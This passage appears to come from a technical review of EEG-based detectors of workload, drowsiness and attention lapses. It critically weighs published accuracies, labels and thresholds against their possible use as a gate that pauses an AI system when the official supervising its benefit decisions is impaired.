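The accuracy of Fan and colleagues' network varied less across the three classes, from 52% to about 75%. It misclassified 19.78% of the high-workload samples as low workload, compared with 38.40% for the earlier classifier. Fan and colleagues consider 82.78% accuracy in distinguishing rest from task sufficient for realistic use, but this distinction would be of little use for a gate in the benefits office, where officials at their desks are nearly always doing a task. Detecting high workload matters more, and they say the accuracy for that is not yet good enough for application.

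Leakage can also occur before the data are split. If a developer uses all the recordings to choose the most informative features before setting some people aside for testing, those people's data have already influenced the classifier. Pušica and colleagues raise this possibility for an experiment with a reported accuracy of 96% over five levels of the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of a printed word. It is unclear from the published description whether the researchers chose the features before or after setting the test people aside.

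### The fall from single tasks to multitasking

To compare studies with different numbers of classes, Pušica and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the accuracy and pₑ is the chance level. An accuracy of 76% gives a kappa of 0.52 with two equally common classes and 0.64 with three. The review then takes the best result for each type of task, excluding results that relied on random splits, difficulty levels so hard that people could no longer cope, or multitasking levels with different subtasks.

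The best results on single tasks are very high. One network was 98.18% accurate (a kappa of about 0.98) at telling whether new people were holding two, four, six or eight letters in memory. An arithmetic study reached 97.2% with two classes based on error rates. On a simulated assembly line, where 23 people put together small items from instructions of varying complexity, accuracy on new people was 90.8% with two classes.

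Accuracy on multitasking tests is much lower when the levels differ only in how often the subtasks demand attention. On the MATB, the simulated flight-crew task, the best accuracy on new people was 76% with two levels. A study with 50 participants reached 66.2% (kappa 0.55) with four levels in a session-independent test, but one of the levels was rest, and the classifier often confused the medium level with the high one. In a simulated air traffic control task with four levels, a classifier tested on new people reached 55% (kappa 0.40) and could not separate the two busiest levels. Confusing the higher levels is a problem for the benefits office, which needs to tell busy officials from overloaded ones and can already tell without EEG whether they are working.

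Some multitasking studies did better, but mostly by making the problem easier. One reached 92%, using windows three and a half minutes long and a high workload level in which events came 24 times as often as in the low level. Another exceeded 80% by raising the high level until each participant made significantly more errors. A gate that detects only true overload might still be useful, but it would detect the overload after the errors had begun.

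The review also reports higher accuracies when ratings replace task difficulty as the label, and Pušica and colleagues conclude that ratings are highly relevant in complex tasks. The evidence for this is weak. Their best example is a network that reached 94.4% accuracy on new people with three levels of the STEW ratings. In those data, distinguishing low workload from the higher levels largely means distinguishing resting from doing the task, and two other models tested on the same ratings scored 67% and 69%. A 25-point jump on a public data set needs replication before anyone relies on it. Their other example is a driving simulator study with 86% accuracy, but a professional rated the workload instead of the drivers.

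Taking the best result in each category also favours lucky results, especially since the study that reported 98.18% had only 13 participants. The difference between single tasks and multitasking is probably too large to be luck alone, but few studies met the criteria, which Pușica and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

Three of the review's four authors worked for mBrainTrain, a company that makes EEG equipment. Its main finding, that accuracy drops in the kind of work customers do, would not help sell that equipment. But the results it discusses include two of the authors' own experiments, the assembly line study and the 50-person MATB study.

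The review excludes experiments that raise workload by adding subtasks, because a classifier might recognise the added subtask instead of the workload. For example, the hardest MATB level adds radio messages, and listening to them changes the EEG whether or not it is demanding. A better algorithm cannot fix this, because the training data don't separate the effect of the subtask from the effect of workload.

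### The same people a week later

In 2021 French researchers organised a competition to test how well classifiers work on a new day. Roy, Hinss and colleagues (2022) describe the design and results in *Retrospective on the First Passive Brain-Computer Interface Competition on Cross-Session Workload Estimation*. Fifteen volunteers did the MATB for five minutes at each of three difficulty levels, in three sessions exactly seven days apart. The organisers cut the recordings into two-second windows and removed what eye and muscle activity they could. The teams received the labels for the first two sessions and had to predict those for the third.

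Ten teams submitted valid results. The winner's accuracy was 54.26%, and the next five teams scored between 43% and 49%. A seventh scored 38.49%, and the last three scored between 31% and 34%, about what guessing would achieve.

The organisers also give an adjusted chance level of 38%, which allows for lucky guesses in a limited test. Each person contributed 447 test windows. With three equally common classes, the standard error of a guesser's accuracy is

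√(⅓ × ⅔ / 447) ≈ 0.022

and two standard errors above 33.3% is about 38%. A classifier for one person has to exceed this figure before anyone can rule out luck with reasonable confidence. The winner did so comfortably on average, but it was still wrong for nearly half the windows. On the kappa scale, 54.26% is 0.31.

Three of the four best entries started from the covariance matrix of each window, a table of how strongly the signals from each pair of electrodes vary together. Riemannian geometry provides a suitable measure of distance between these matrices, so a classifier can assign a window to the workload level whose matrices are closest to its own. The winning team also chose electrodes separately for each person, keeping 18 to 32 of the 61.

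The three teams that scored at chance had all used deep learning. Their networks did very well in the teams' own checks on the first two sessions but failed on the third. Roy and colleagues suggest that the networks were too large for the amount of training data. A smaller network with built-in assumptions about electrode layout came second, so deep learning itself was not the problem. The drop on the third session also shows why it is useful to withhold test labels from developers, who can tune a model to any data whose labels they know.

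The competition is now five years old, and in some ways it was harder than a real gate's task. Teams had to classify two-second windows, whereas a gate could average its scores over a minute. No team used unlabelled data from the third session to adjust its classifier, but a gate could make a similar adjustment every morning. In another way the competition was too easy, because the levels differed in their subtasks as well as in workload. The low level consisted of tracking a target and monitoring gauges, the medium level added fuel management, and the high level added radio messages and a faster target. Some of the 54.26% accuracy may therefore come from recognising subtasks, and accuracy for workload alone could have been lower.

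The recordings belong to a larger project, which Hinss, Jahanpour and colleagues (2023) describe in *Open multi-session and multi-task EEG cognitive Dataset for passive brain-computer Interface Applications*. The project's data set, COG-BCI, has more than 100 hours of EEG from 29 people, again in three weekly sessions. Besides the MATB, the participants did a reaction-time task for vigilance, a task with conflicting arrows, and the n-back task, in which people watch a series of digits and press a key when the current digit matches the one n places earlier.

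The MATB levels have the same weakness as in the competition. The n-back levels are much better matched, because people see the same kind of digit at the same pace and press the key equally often at every level, though the hardest level includes a few extra trials designed to mislead. COG-BCI also contains ratings of mental effort and sleepiness, so researchers can compare labels based on task difficulty with those based on participants' own judgement. All but four of the participants were students, and their average age was 24, so the data provide little evidence about officials in their fifties.

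### Pretrained EEG models

Since the competition, developers have tried to overcome the shortage of labelled EEG with an approach also used for language models. They first train a large network on thousands of hours of unlabelled EEG, often by hiding parts of the signal and having the network fill them in. They then adapt it to a particular purpose with a small amount of labelled data. In principle, such a network could learn how EEG varies between people and headsets before it is trained on any workload labels.

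*OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten pretrained models on 58 tasks from 54 data sets. One task is to classify three levels of workload from two-second EEG windows. The paper cites COG-BCI as the source for this task but uses data from only 12 people.

In their main, subject-independent test, they freeze each pretrained network, train a simple linear classifier on its output for some people, and test the classifier on others. On the workload task, the ten models' balanced accuracies ranged from 0.333 (chance) to 0.496 (NeuroLM). BrainOmni, the best model across all tasks, scored 0.444. REVE, pretrained on more than 61,000 hours of EEG from about 24,000 people, scored 0.409.

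The 2021 competition's classifiers had two earlier sessions from each test person, while these models had none, so the drop from 54.26% to 0.496 does not show that the field has gone backwards. The newer result is also very uncertain. Lu and colleagues put about a tenth of the people into each test group, which is one or two people out of 12, and repeated the test with three different divisions, so the scores may depend on as few as three people.

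A second data set, with 36 people and two classes based on mental arithmetic, gave similarly weak results. Most of the ten models scored between 0.48 and 0.53, where chance is 0.50.

Lu and colleagues also ran a test that should have been easier, because the training data included other trials from the same people. On the workload task, all ten models scored between 0.24 and 0.36, which is about chance. This may be because each trial contained a single workload level. A model that recognised the person would then tend to predict the levels it had seen from that person in training, and these would often be wrong for the trial held back. If so, recognising the person would have raised the score in STEW and lowered it here, without giving a gate any information about workload in either case.

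The case for pretraining is stronger when developers fine-tune the whole network, adjusting it to the task, instead of freezing it. After fine-tuning, seven of the ten pretrained models had a better average rank across all the tasks than the stronger of two conventional networks without pretraining, compared with five when the pretrained networks were frozen. On a task with three levels of vigilance, fine-tuning raised BrainOmni's score from a low 0.432 to 0.505, while the two conventional networks scored about 0.34. But another pretrained model, FEMBA, fell from 0.414 to 0.321 on the same task.

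Larger models and models pretrained on more data sets also tended to rank higher, which gives some reason to expect improvement as developers pool more recordings. However, this trend is an average over very different uses, including sleep staging and epilepsy detection, and it did not hold consistently for workload. CBraMod, with 5 million parameters, scored 0.470 on workload, well above REVE, which has 69 million.

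Pretrained models also need enough electrodes. When Lu and colleagues blanked out 60% or more of the electrodes at random, the performance of most models fell nearly to chance. A model designed for few electrodes might do better, but an office could not assume that a model tested with 61 electrodes would work with seven.

### Recalibration and differences between people

A gate can work for some officials and not for others. If the classifier's accuracy varied between officials as much as the 51% and 97% in the treadmill experiment, pauses would be practically random for an official at the lower end, who could not tell this from the published average.

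Differences of this size also make small tests unreliable. If accuracies vary between people with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the standard error of the average is about 7 points with three people and about 2 points with 30. With three people, a true average of 65% could easily be measured as 55% or 75%.

The obvious remedy is for the developer to recalibrate the classifier with a short recording from the person who will use it. *Subject-Specific Cognitive Workload Classification Using EEG-Based Functional Connectivity and Deep Learning* (Gupta, Siddhad and colleagues, 2021) cites a comparison by Appriou and colleagues with two workload classes. Classifiers reached 72.7% accuracy when trained on the person's own data and 63.7% when trained on other people's. The nine-point gain would remove about a quarter of the errors, but part of it may disappear on another day if the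 personal data for training and testing came from the same session.

The 2021 competition suggests that calibration does not last long. Every classifier could use half an hour of labelled data from the same person, recorded one and two weeks earlier, yet the best reached only 54%. A recording from the same morning might help more, since it would reflect the electrodes' position and the person's state that day. The competition did not test this because the third session had no labelled data.

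If twelve officials each spent ten minutes every morning recalibrating the classifier on labelled easy and hard practice claims, the team would lose two hours of work a day. Domain adaptation avoids the need for labels by shifting and stretching the new person's data until it resembles the training data overall. The network that scored 98.18% on the letter-memory task used this method. In a MATB study with three workload levels, domain adaptation reached 75% on new people, but the levels differed in their subtasks.

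Domain adaptation works best when the new recording contains roughly the same mixture of states as the training data. Experiments ensure this by giving everyone the same number of easy and hard blocks. This is a problem for a gate used at work, where the mixture can change from day to day. If an official has an entirely quiet morning, a method that rescales the new data to match the training data could make the busiest part look like overload. On the first day of a backlog, when nearly every hour is hard, the same method could make the less demanding hours look like low workload.

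### From one task to another

A developer could train the classifier on a standard laboratory task instead of collecting data in the office. Whether this works depends on how similar the EEG pattern of high workload is across tasks.

Pušica and colleagues cite several failures, including that of Baldwin and Penaranda (2012), who trained classifiers on three memory tasks. Accuracy was 86% to 89% within each task, but it fell below chance when they trained a classifier on one task and tested it on another. A result below chance can be bad luck, but it can also mean that the pattern that indicated high workload in one task indicated low workload in the other. A gate that relied on a reversed pattern would be worse than no gate, because it would pause the AI system when the official was coping and let decisions through when the official was not.

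In another study, researchers trained a classifier on an n-back task and applied it to people in a flight simulator. Its workload estimates did not correlate with the difficulty of the flight. The office would be attempting a similar transfer between tasks, because reviewing claims is at least as different from an n-back task as flying is.

The successes the review reports all had favourable conditions. A classifier reached 89% across an n-back task and an addition task, but the addition task also required people to remember numbers, and participants had found the two tasks about equally demanding. Two other studies shared one set of n-back and arithmetic recordings and reached 87% and 94%. The hard levels in those recordings were much harder than the easy ones, with three-digit rather than one-digit sums. A classifier trained and tested on four versions of the n-back task, which differed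 only in what people had to remember, reached 81.3% with three workload levels.

These results show that some pattern carries over, at least between tasks that use memory in a similar way. A developer could try training the classifier on a task that resembles the office work, for example by having officials review old claims with known answers. However, this would still require collecting data in the office.

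The 2023 theta-based method by Gallegos Ayala and colleagues labelled most trials in five new tasks as workload, but it was less successful once eye activity was removed. It also did no better than chance at separating high from low workload. The method may have detected only that people were doing something instead of resting, which is much less than a gate would need.

In the benefits office, a classifier trained elsewhere would have to work on a new person, a new day and a new task at the same time. The drops in performance from each change may not add up exactly, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The task could also change after a classifier is trained in the office, for instance if a new version of the AI system writes longer explanations and officials spend more of their time reading. The office would therefore have to repeat the test after such changes, with people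 whose data the developer had not used.

The table gives the main results together with the test behind each one. Accuracies with different numbers of classes are not directly comparable.

| Study | Test design | Classes | Chance level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, STEW | Other parts of the same recordings | 3 | 33% if equally common; probably 43–55% for always answering "low" | 99.2% |
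| Fan and colleagues, STEW | New people | 3 | As above | 66.8% |
| Best letter-memory result in Pušica and colleagues | New people | 4 | 25% | 98.2% |
| Best MATB result on new people in Pušica and colleagues | New people | 2 | 50% | 76% |
| 50-person MATB study in Pušica and colleagues | New session or block | 4, including rest | 25% | 66.2% |
| Air traffic control task in Pušica and colleagues | New people | 4 | 25% | 55% |
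| Competition winner in Roy and colleagues | Same people, a week later | 3, with added subtasks | 33% (38% adjusted) | 54.3% |
| Best frozen model in Lu and colleagues | New people | 3 | 33% | 49.6% (balanced) |
| Appriou and colleagues, cited by Gupta and colleagues | Person's own data; new people | 2 | 50% | 72.7%; 63.7% |
| N-back and arithmetic, best result in Pušica and colleagues | New task | 2, far apart in difficulty | 50% | 94% |
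| Baldwin and Penaranda, cited by Pušica and colleagues | Same task; new task | – | – | 86–89%; below chance |

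## Testing detectors of fatigue and lapses of attention

An official might approve a wrong refusal for reasons other than overload. On a quiet afternoon, the same official may get sleepy, check less carefully as the hours pass, or daydream while a letter is on the screen. These failures happen over different time scales, so a detector that catches one may miss the others. They also differ in what can serve as ground truth, the measure developers treat as the correct answer when training and testing a detector.

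| Target | Time scale | Usual ground truth | Main weakness of that measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | Minutes | Eye closure or slow reactions | People can be sleepy with open eyes, or slow for other reasons |
| Declining vigilance over a watch (a long spell of monitoring) | Tens of minutes to hours | Share of signals missed in each period | Signals are rare, so the share is uncertain |
| Momentary lapse, such as mind wandering or a missed alarm | Seconds | Thought probes or single missed signals | People misjudge their own thoughts, and a miss has many possible causes |

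### Establishing when someone was impaired

SEED-VIG, a public data set, contains EEG from people who drove in a simulator for about two hours while eye-tracking glasses recorded their eyelids. Its label is PERCLOS, the proportion of time for which the eyes are closed. *Fusion of Multiscale Features Via Centralized Sparse-attention Network for EEG Decoding* (2025) gives the formula, which researchers apply to every eight seconds of driving:

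PERCLOS = (blink time + closure time) / length of the interval

A driver counts as fatigued if their eyes are closed more than 35% of the time, or 2.8 seconds in an eight-second window. A driver whose eyes are closed for 2.7 seconds is therefore classed as alert and one whose eyes are closed for 2.9 seconds as fatigued, although they hardly differ.

Eye closure is an especially problematic label for EEG because blinks and closed eyes both change the recording. A classifier could match the label by detecting only whether the driver's eyes are closed, without measuring anything else about the driver's brain. A camera can detect eye closure directly.

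The sustained-attention driving data set uses reaction times instead. In the original experiment, 27 people drove in a virtual-reality simulator for 90 minutes at a time. The car drifted out of its lane at random moments, and the driver had to steer back at once. *Calibration-Free EEG-based Driver Drowsiness Detection with Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Jang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers turn these reactions into labels. They compare the driver's reaction time to the current drift, and the average over the 90 seconds before it, with the driver's normal alert reaction time. If both are below 1.5 times the alert time, they label the driver alert, and if both are above 2.5 times, drowsy.

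If a driver's alert reaction time is 0.8 seconds, the limits are 1.2 and 2.0 seconds. A driver who has been reacting in 0.9 seconds and suddenly takes 3 seconds meets neither condition, so that drift gets no label. Leaving out such cases makes the label a cleaner measure of lasting drowsiness, but it excludes the isolated lapses that might matter most to a supervisor. It also excludes borderline cases, which a live detector would still have to classify.

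The natural way to measure a decline over a whole watch is to compare how many signals a person misses early and late. Suppose the office plants ten wrong refusals an hour, and an official misses two in the first hour and four in the third. The standard error of the difference is about 20 percentage points, as large as the difference, so the apparent decline could easily be due to chance. Electrode contact also changes over a watch, so a classifier can distinguish late recordings from early ones without detecting any loss of vigilance.

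Mind wandering has no reliable outward sign, so researchers often use thought probes, which interrupt people at unpredictable moments to ask whether they were thinking about the task. The answer depends on people noticing and admitting that their thoughts had strayed, and it doesn't show when the straying began. Each probe also brings attention back to the task, so asking too often changes what researchers want to measure.

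### Drowsiness detection on new drivers

Yip, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaGateNet*, tested the same network design on both driving data sets. On SEED-VIG, with three levels of eye closure, its accuracy was 81.9% when the training and test windows came from the same people, and so from the same drives, but 55.6% on new people. On a version of the sustained-attention set with equal numbers of alert and drowsy windows, accuracy fell from 96.8% on the same people to 83.2% on new people.

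The 55.6% overstates how well the full network performs. Its balanced accuracy on new people was 48.3%, where chance is 33%. Yip and colleagues also tested a stripped-down network, which had an accuracy of 43.7% but a balanced accuracy of only 33.4%, about what a classifier would score by giving the same answer nearly every time. The most common class therefore probably makes up about 44% of the windows.

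*LBSNet* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a very small network to sort SEED-VIG windows into alert and fatigued, divided at a PERCLOS of 0.35. The network's accuracy on new people was 62.7%, the best of the eight networks tested. But if none of the three classes exceeds 44% of the data, as estimated above, alert windows make up at most 44%, and always answering "fatigued" would be right at least 56% of the time. LBSNet would then beat that baseline by at most about seven points. EEGNet, a standard network for EEG, scored 56.9% and may not have beaten it.

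Pretrained models have not solved the problem. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, the best frozen model classified three levels of eye closure in new people with a balanced accuracy of 0.44. When predicting the PERCLOS value itself, most models did about the same as or worse than always guessing the average.

The number of people in SEED-VIG is unclear. Lu and colleagues count 21 and Jia and colleagues count 23, though both report 20,355 windows. If two people drove twice, researchers who treated each recording as a different person could have put the same driver in both the training and test data. The effect on the averages would probably be small, since this would involve only two people.

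Results on the sustained-attention set are better but differ between papers. Jia and colleagues reached 73.7% on new people, almost ten points below Yip and colleagues, although both used the same 2,022 windows from 11 drivers. EEGNet did about equally well in both papers, at 67.4% and 69.0%, so Yip and colleagues' newer network may be better. But each round of testing covered only about two drivers, and that network's accuracy had a standard deviation of six points between rounds. Yip and colleagues also used a single random division of the drivers, whereas Jia and colleagues averaged over five random seeds.

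The data from those 11 drivers come only from sessions with at least 50 alert and 50 drowsy windows, a requirement that excluded anyone who stayed awake throughout. The results therefore provide little evidence of how often the detector would wrongly flag someone who never gets drowsy, which probably describes most officials on a normal day.

### Adapting to a driver without labels

Jang and colleagues tried to close the gap between known and new drivers without a calibration session. They trained EEGNet on ten of the 11 drivers, then let it adapt as it processed the last driver's recording, without using that driver's labels. They repeated this for each driver. After each three-second window, the software adjusted a few scaling parameters to move the network's outputs closer to a clear "alert" or "drowsy" classification. It also stored a small set of recent windows, dropped old or unreliable-looking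 ones, and compared each new window with the average alert and average drowsy patterns in that set.

Adaptation raised the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flags that are correct), from 67.2% to 81.7%. If half the windows were drowsy, a detector that flagged every window would score 67%, so the starting score is less impressive than it sounds. The area under the curve is easier to interpret, and it rose from 0.73 to 0.84. Sensitivity rose from 67% to 91% without a loss of precision.

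The adapted score was above 85% for seven of the 11 drivers, but for one it was 28%, slightly lower than without adaptation. An employer could not tell in advance which officials would resemble that driver without collecting labelled data from each of them, which adapting without labels was meant to avoid.

Adaptation can also make a detector much worse. Jang and colleagues tested seven existing adaptation methods on the same network, and six performed worse than no adaptation. One reduced the F1 score to 6%. They attribute such failures largely to recalculating the network's normal range from the incoming windows, which may all come from a long alert stretch. Their own method keeps the normal range learned from the other drivers.

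| Study | Label | Classes | Known people | New people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yip and colleagues | Eye closure | 3 | 81.9% | 55.6% (48.3% balanced) |
| Best frozen model in Lu and colleagues | Eye closure | 3 | – | 44.0% (balanced) |
| Jia and colleagues | Eye closure | 2 | – | 62.7% |
| Yip and colleagues | Reaction time | 2 | 96.8% | 83.2% |
| Jia and colleagues | Reaction time | 2 | – | 73.7% |
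| Jang and colleagues | Reaction time | 2 | – | F1 67.2%; 81.7% with adaptation |

### Cameras and steering as competitors

A camera can track a driver's eyelids, and sensors in the car can record steering. In the benefits office, a webcam and the timing of mouse clicks could serve the same purpose without officials having to wear anything, so EEG would need to detect something these methods miss.

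Neither driving data set can show whether EEG improves on other measures of fatigue and inattention, because each takes its labels from one of those measures. SEED-VIG bases its labels on eye closure, so a camera that measured eye closure perfectly would match them every time. The sustained-attention set labels only windows in which the driver's average reaction time over the previous 90 seconds was clearly normal or clearly slow, and the label always agrees with that average. A program given the driver's alert reaction time and the last 90 seconds of steering data would therefore classify every window correctly, while the EEG networks reached 74% to 83%.

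This means that the score depends on who supplies the label, not that steering measures drowsiness perfectly. Officials would also provide far fewer reaction times than these drivers did.

Steering-based detectors have also had reliability problems. *Comparison of Lightweight Methods for Vehicle Dynamics-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2025) reports an attempt to reproduce published methods on open data; several results differed significantly from the original claims. The best of the four methods had an accuracy of 88% and an area under the curve of 0.85. This area under the curve is close to the 0.84 that Jang and colleagues obtained with EEG, but the two figures would be comparable only if they came from the same drivers with the same labels.

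A fair comparison of EEG with video and mouse timing needs a label that comes from none of them. The office could plant wrong refusals among real cases, record all three measures from the same officials, and test how well each predicts which planted refusals the officials miss. The most useful figure would be how much adding EEG improves predictions based on video and mouse timing.

### Mind wandering and missed alarms

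In *Feasibility of an EEG-based dynamic suboptimal cognitive monitoring for field neuroergonomics*, Shahrokhi, Ahmed and colleagues tried to use a classifier to distinguish mind wandering, effort withdrawal (giving up on a task that seems too hard), inattentional blindness (failing to see something unexpected while concentrating) and a "comfort zone" in which none of these occurs. They eventually want to monitor construction workers, but they recorded ten people in a quiet room, using a headset with 19 dry electrodes.

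They produced each lapse with a different task:

- For mind wandering, people pressed a key for every digit except 3. The researchers labelled the five seconds before each mistake as mind wandering.
- For effort withdrawal, people did an n-back task that became harder until they had to remember seven digits back. The researchers labelled this last level as effort withdrawal.
- For inattentional blindness, people sorted letters and numbers under rules that kept changing. The researchers labelled the first 30 seconds after each change.

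Shahrokhi and colleagues tested two classifiers. The better one was 72% accurate when windows from the same recordings could appear in both training and test data, and 68% accurate on periods held out of training. When they held out both the person and the recording context, accuracy fell to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Because both changed at once, the test doesn't show how much of the drop came from testing on new people.

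The 68% is a doubtful measure of how well the classifier detects lapses. Each type of lapse came from a different task, so the classifier could have recognised the task instead. The digit task also came towards the end of the session, so tiredness alone would make its EEG differ. None of the labels were based on people's reports of what they were thinking. The label for inattentional blindness covered 30 seconds in which the researchers expected people to concentrate hard, whether or not anyone missed anything. For effort withdrawal, the researchers confirmed the label by noting that an EEG engagement index dropped at the hardest level, and then trained the classifier on features of the same EEG.

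The mistakes in the digit task are the most useful part of the design because they are real failures at known times. A classifier that could recognise the five seconds before a mistake in new people doing the same task would give a system a few seconds' warning. But people also make mistakes in this task because they have fallen into a fast rhythm, so a mistake may not mean that their thoughts had wandered. This classifier's overall accuracy of 27% gives no reason to expect such a warning from it.

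In the real-flight alarm experiment, the EEG responses that distinguished missed alarms came only after the alarm sounded. A system that detected a weak response could repeat the alarm, which might be very useful in a cockpit. Predicting the miss would require a difference in the EEG before the alarm.

The sustained-attention driving experiment has the right timing for such a test because it uses the three seconds of EEG before the car starts to drift. But its labelling rule keeps a slow reaction only if the driver had already been reacting slowly for a minute and a half, so a successful classifier predicts only that a drowsy driver will stay drowsy for a few more seconds. Researchers could test for true early warning by keeping the isolated slow reactions that the rule removes.

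### Classifying errors during flight

McGuire and Moshfeghi (2025), in *On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment*, trained classifiers on errors without first estimating a mental state. Nine commercial pilots did tasks on a tablet fixed to the cockpit window while another pilot flew the plane. They tracked the position of convoys from radio messages, classified targets on the ground and had five seconds to acknowledge each warning. The software recorded the time of every error. The pilots did the tasks on the ground, in level flight, and in three-minute spirals at twice the force of gravity.

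The classifiers labeled one-second windows of data as errors or non-errors, and the data contained equal numbers of each. On pilots whose data weren't used for training, classifiers using EEG were 86.8% accurate in the air and 88.6% on the ground. Those using heart signals performed close to chance. Eye tracking reached 81.6% in the air, but only four of the nine pilots could wear the glasses, so the five-point difference between EEG and eye tracking comes from different groups of pilots.

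These figures are very good for new people in a moving aircraft, but they don't show that EEG can predict an error. McGuire and Moshfeghi acknowledge that they classified errors after the event and did not try to predict them. They still conclude that detecting precursors is feasible, although their experiment did not test this. In the benefits office, a signal that follows the error could still prompt a second look at a letter before it goes out, if the official's brain reacts to the mistake. An official who approves a wrong refusal in good faith may not have that reaction.

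It is also unclear what the classifier detected. Errors in these tasks often coincided with a visible event, such as a target leaving the screen or a warning timing out, and pilots may have moved their eyes or hands differently at those moments. McGuire and Moshfeghi filtered the EEG but did not separate out eye activity, and the eye tracker's 81.6% shows that gaze and pupil data alone were quite informative.

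Lu and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about generalising from this result. On their data set of error-related potentials from six people, all ten frozen models scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on new people, where chance is 0.50. Models trained specifically for this signal might do much better, and a test group of one person gives an unreliable average. Still, error signals are evidently not uniform enough across people for just any good general model to detect them.

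To predict errors, a detector would have to use only data recorded before the official decides. It would also have to outperform simple predictors such as the time of day, the length of the letter and the official's reaction times, which did better than the EEG engagement index in the experiment by Bjegojević and colleagues.

### The lapse an AI supervisor is most likely to have

Of the three targets, drowsiness has the best evidence. Several groups have used public data to test detectors on new people, and the results are clearly above chance when the labels come from reaction times. Drowsiness also lasts long enough for a gate to average the detector's scores over a minute and still act in time. The evidence for detecting a decline in attention over a watch is weaker, partly because data sets with "vigilance" in their name may measure something else. SEED-VIG, for example, bases its labels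 on eyelid closure, but a person whose eyes are open can still miss much of what appears on a screen.

Drowsiness matters most for someone who monitors a system through the night, when nothing happens for long stretches. An official who reviews letters during the day has to read and click every minute or so, which probably keeps most people awake but does not keep them attentive. If the AI system is right 98 times out of 100, the work resembles the digit task used by Shahrokhi and colleagues, in which people repeat the same response and only rarely have to withhold it. Such reviewers are more likely to approve a wrong refusal out of habit, trust or a moment's inattention than because they are falling asleep. This is a judgement based on the structure of the work, since none of these experiments observed people supervising AI decisions.

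A gate would also have very little time to respond to that kind of lapse. If an official spends fifteen seconds on a letter and stops reading for five of them, the letter may be sent before a smoothed score crosses the threshold.

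## Setting the threshold and counting false pauses

A classifier only produces a score, so someone has to choose the threshold at which the AI system pauses. In the benefits office the threshold was 0.8. A lower threshold would catch more periods when the official is impaired, but would also cause more false pauses, which are pauses that begin while the official is fit to supervise.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off at every threshold by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (100% minus specificity). At the lowest threshold, the gate flags everything, so both are 100%. At the highest, it flags nothing, so both are 0%. The better the classifier, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner, where sensitivity is 100% and there are no false alarms.

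In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) set thresholds for a system that changed the radar display of trainee air traffic controllers when their EEG indicated high workload. Each of the 12 trainees handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic. The researchers used these recordings to draw an ROC curve for each trainee and chose the threshold whose point on the curve was closest to the top left corner. The thresholds averaged 0.48, and cross-validated accuracy averaged 75%, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

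Choosing the closest point made sense for these recordings because half of the traffic was hard. If officials were impaired only 5% of the time, there would be 19 fit periods for every impaired one. The same method would then set the threshold too low, unless missing an impaired period did about 19 times as much harm as a false pause.

### Smoothing and delay

*Neuroergonomics*, a review of brain measurement at work, notes that EEG could in principle sample an operator up to about 30 times a second. A gate can't act that fast because single scores are noisy. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) describes a workload classifier that uses one-second windows, which are short enough to follow a conversation. Aricò and colleagues averaged their scores over 30 seconds. They worked with air traffic control and human-factors experts to choose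 a length that balanced following changes in workload against switching the display at a suitable rate.

A 30-second average responds too slowly to gate a decision that the official reviews in five seconds. In the earlier example, a ten-second average took nine seconds to pass the threshold of 0.8 after a jump from 0.3 to 0.9. A 30-second average takes 25 seconds, and by then the official is starting on the sixth letter. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would shorten the delay to ten seconds but cause more false pauses. Jones's *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* describes the same tradeoff in collision warnings, where earlier alerts give drivers more time to respond but are more often unnecessary. The office could also hold every letter for a minute before sending it, so that the gate could still stop letters reviewed during a lapse.

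Smoothing also removes less noise than the square-root rule for averaging predicts, because that rule assumes independent scores. Aricò and colleagues used two-second windows that started an eighth of a second apart, so 30 seconds contained about 240 scores. If those scores were independent, averaging them would reduce the noise by a factor of about 15 (√240). But neighbouring windows shared 94% of their data, and only 15 windows fit into 30 seconds without overlap. Averaging 15 independent scores would reduce the noise by a factor of about 3.9 (√15).

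Even those 15 are not independent, because a frown or a loose electrode can affect several in a row. If the correlation between neighbouring scores is ρ and fades steadily with distance, n scores are worth roughly

n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 15 windows are worth about five, and averaging divides the noise by 2.2. An error that lasts the whole 30 seconds does not shrink at all. Labels can overlap too: *Driver drowsiness estimation using EEG signals with a dynamical encoder–decoder modeling framework* calculates eye closure over one-minute windows that each share 30 seconds with the next, so two neighbouring labels are not two separate observations of the driver.

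A smoothed score can still hover around the threshold. If successive scores are 0.78, 0.82, 0.79, 0.81, 0.77, 0.70 and 0.59, a single threshold of 0.8 produces two short pauses. If the gate instead started a pause above 0.8 and ended it only below 0.6, the same scores would produce one longer pause. Using separate thresholds avoids rapid switching, but a false pause would last longer. Aricò and colleagues used one threshold for both directions and relied on the 30-second average to keep the display steady.

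### False pauses in one shift

In this invented example, an eight-hour shift contains 960 half-minute windows, and the official is impaired in 5% of them, or 48. With a sensitivity of 75%, the gate flags 36 of those 48. With a specificity of 75%, it also flags a quarter of the 912 windows in which the official is fit, or 228. The official is therefore impaired in only 36 of the 264 flagged windows, or about 14%.

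Flagged windows tend to occur in runs, so the 228 false alarms would cause fewer than 228 separate interruptions. They would still add up to almost two hours of false pauses.

If specificity were 95%, there would be about 46 false alarms, and 44% of the flags would be warranted. But the office could not achieve this by raising the threshold alone, because that would also lower sensitivity. The table shows how the same classifier would perform at five thresholds, assuming that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both states.

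| Specificity | Sensitivity | True alarms | False alarms | Share warranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 44 | 456 | 9% |
| 75% | 75% | 36 | 228 | 14% |
| 90% | 53% | 25 | 91 | 22% |
| 95% | 38% | 18 | 46 | 29% |
| 99% | 16% | 8 | 9 | 46% |

Reaching 44% without losing sensitivity would require a much better classifier, with an area under the curve of about 0.95 instead of 0.83.

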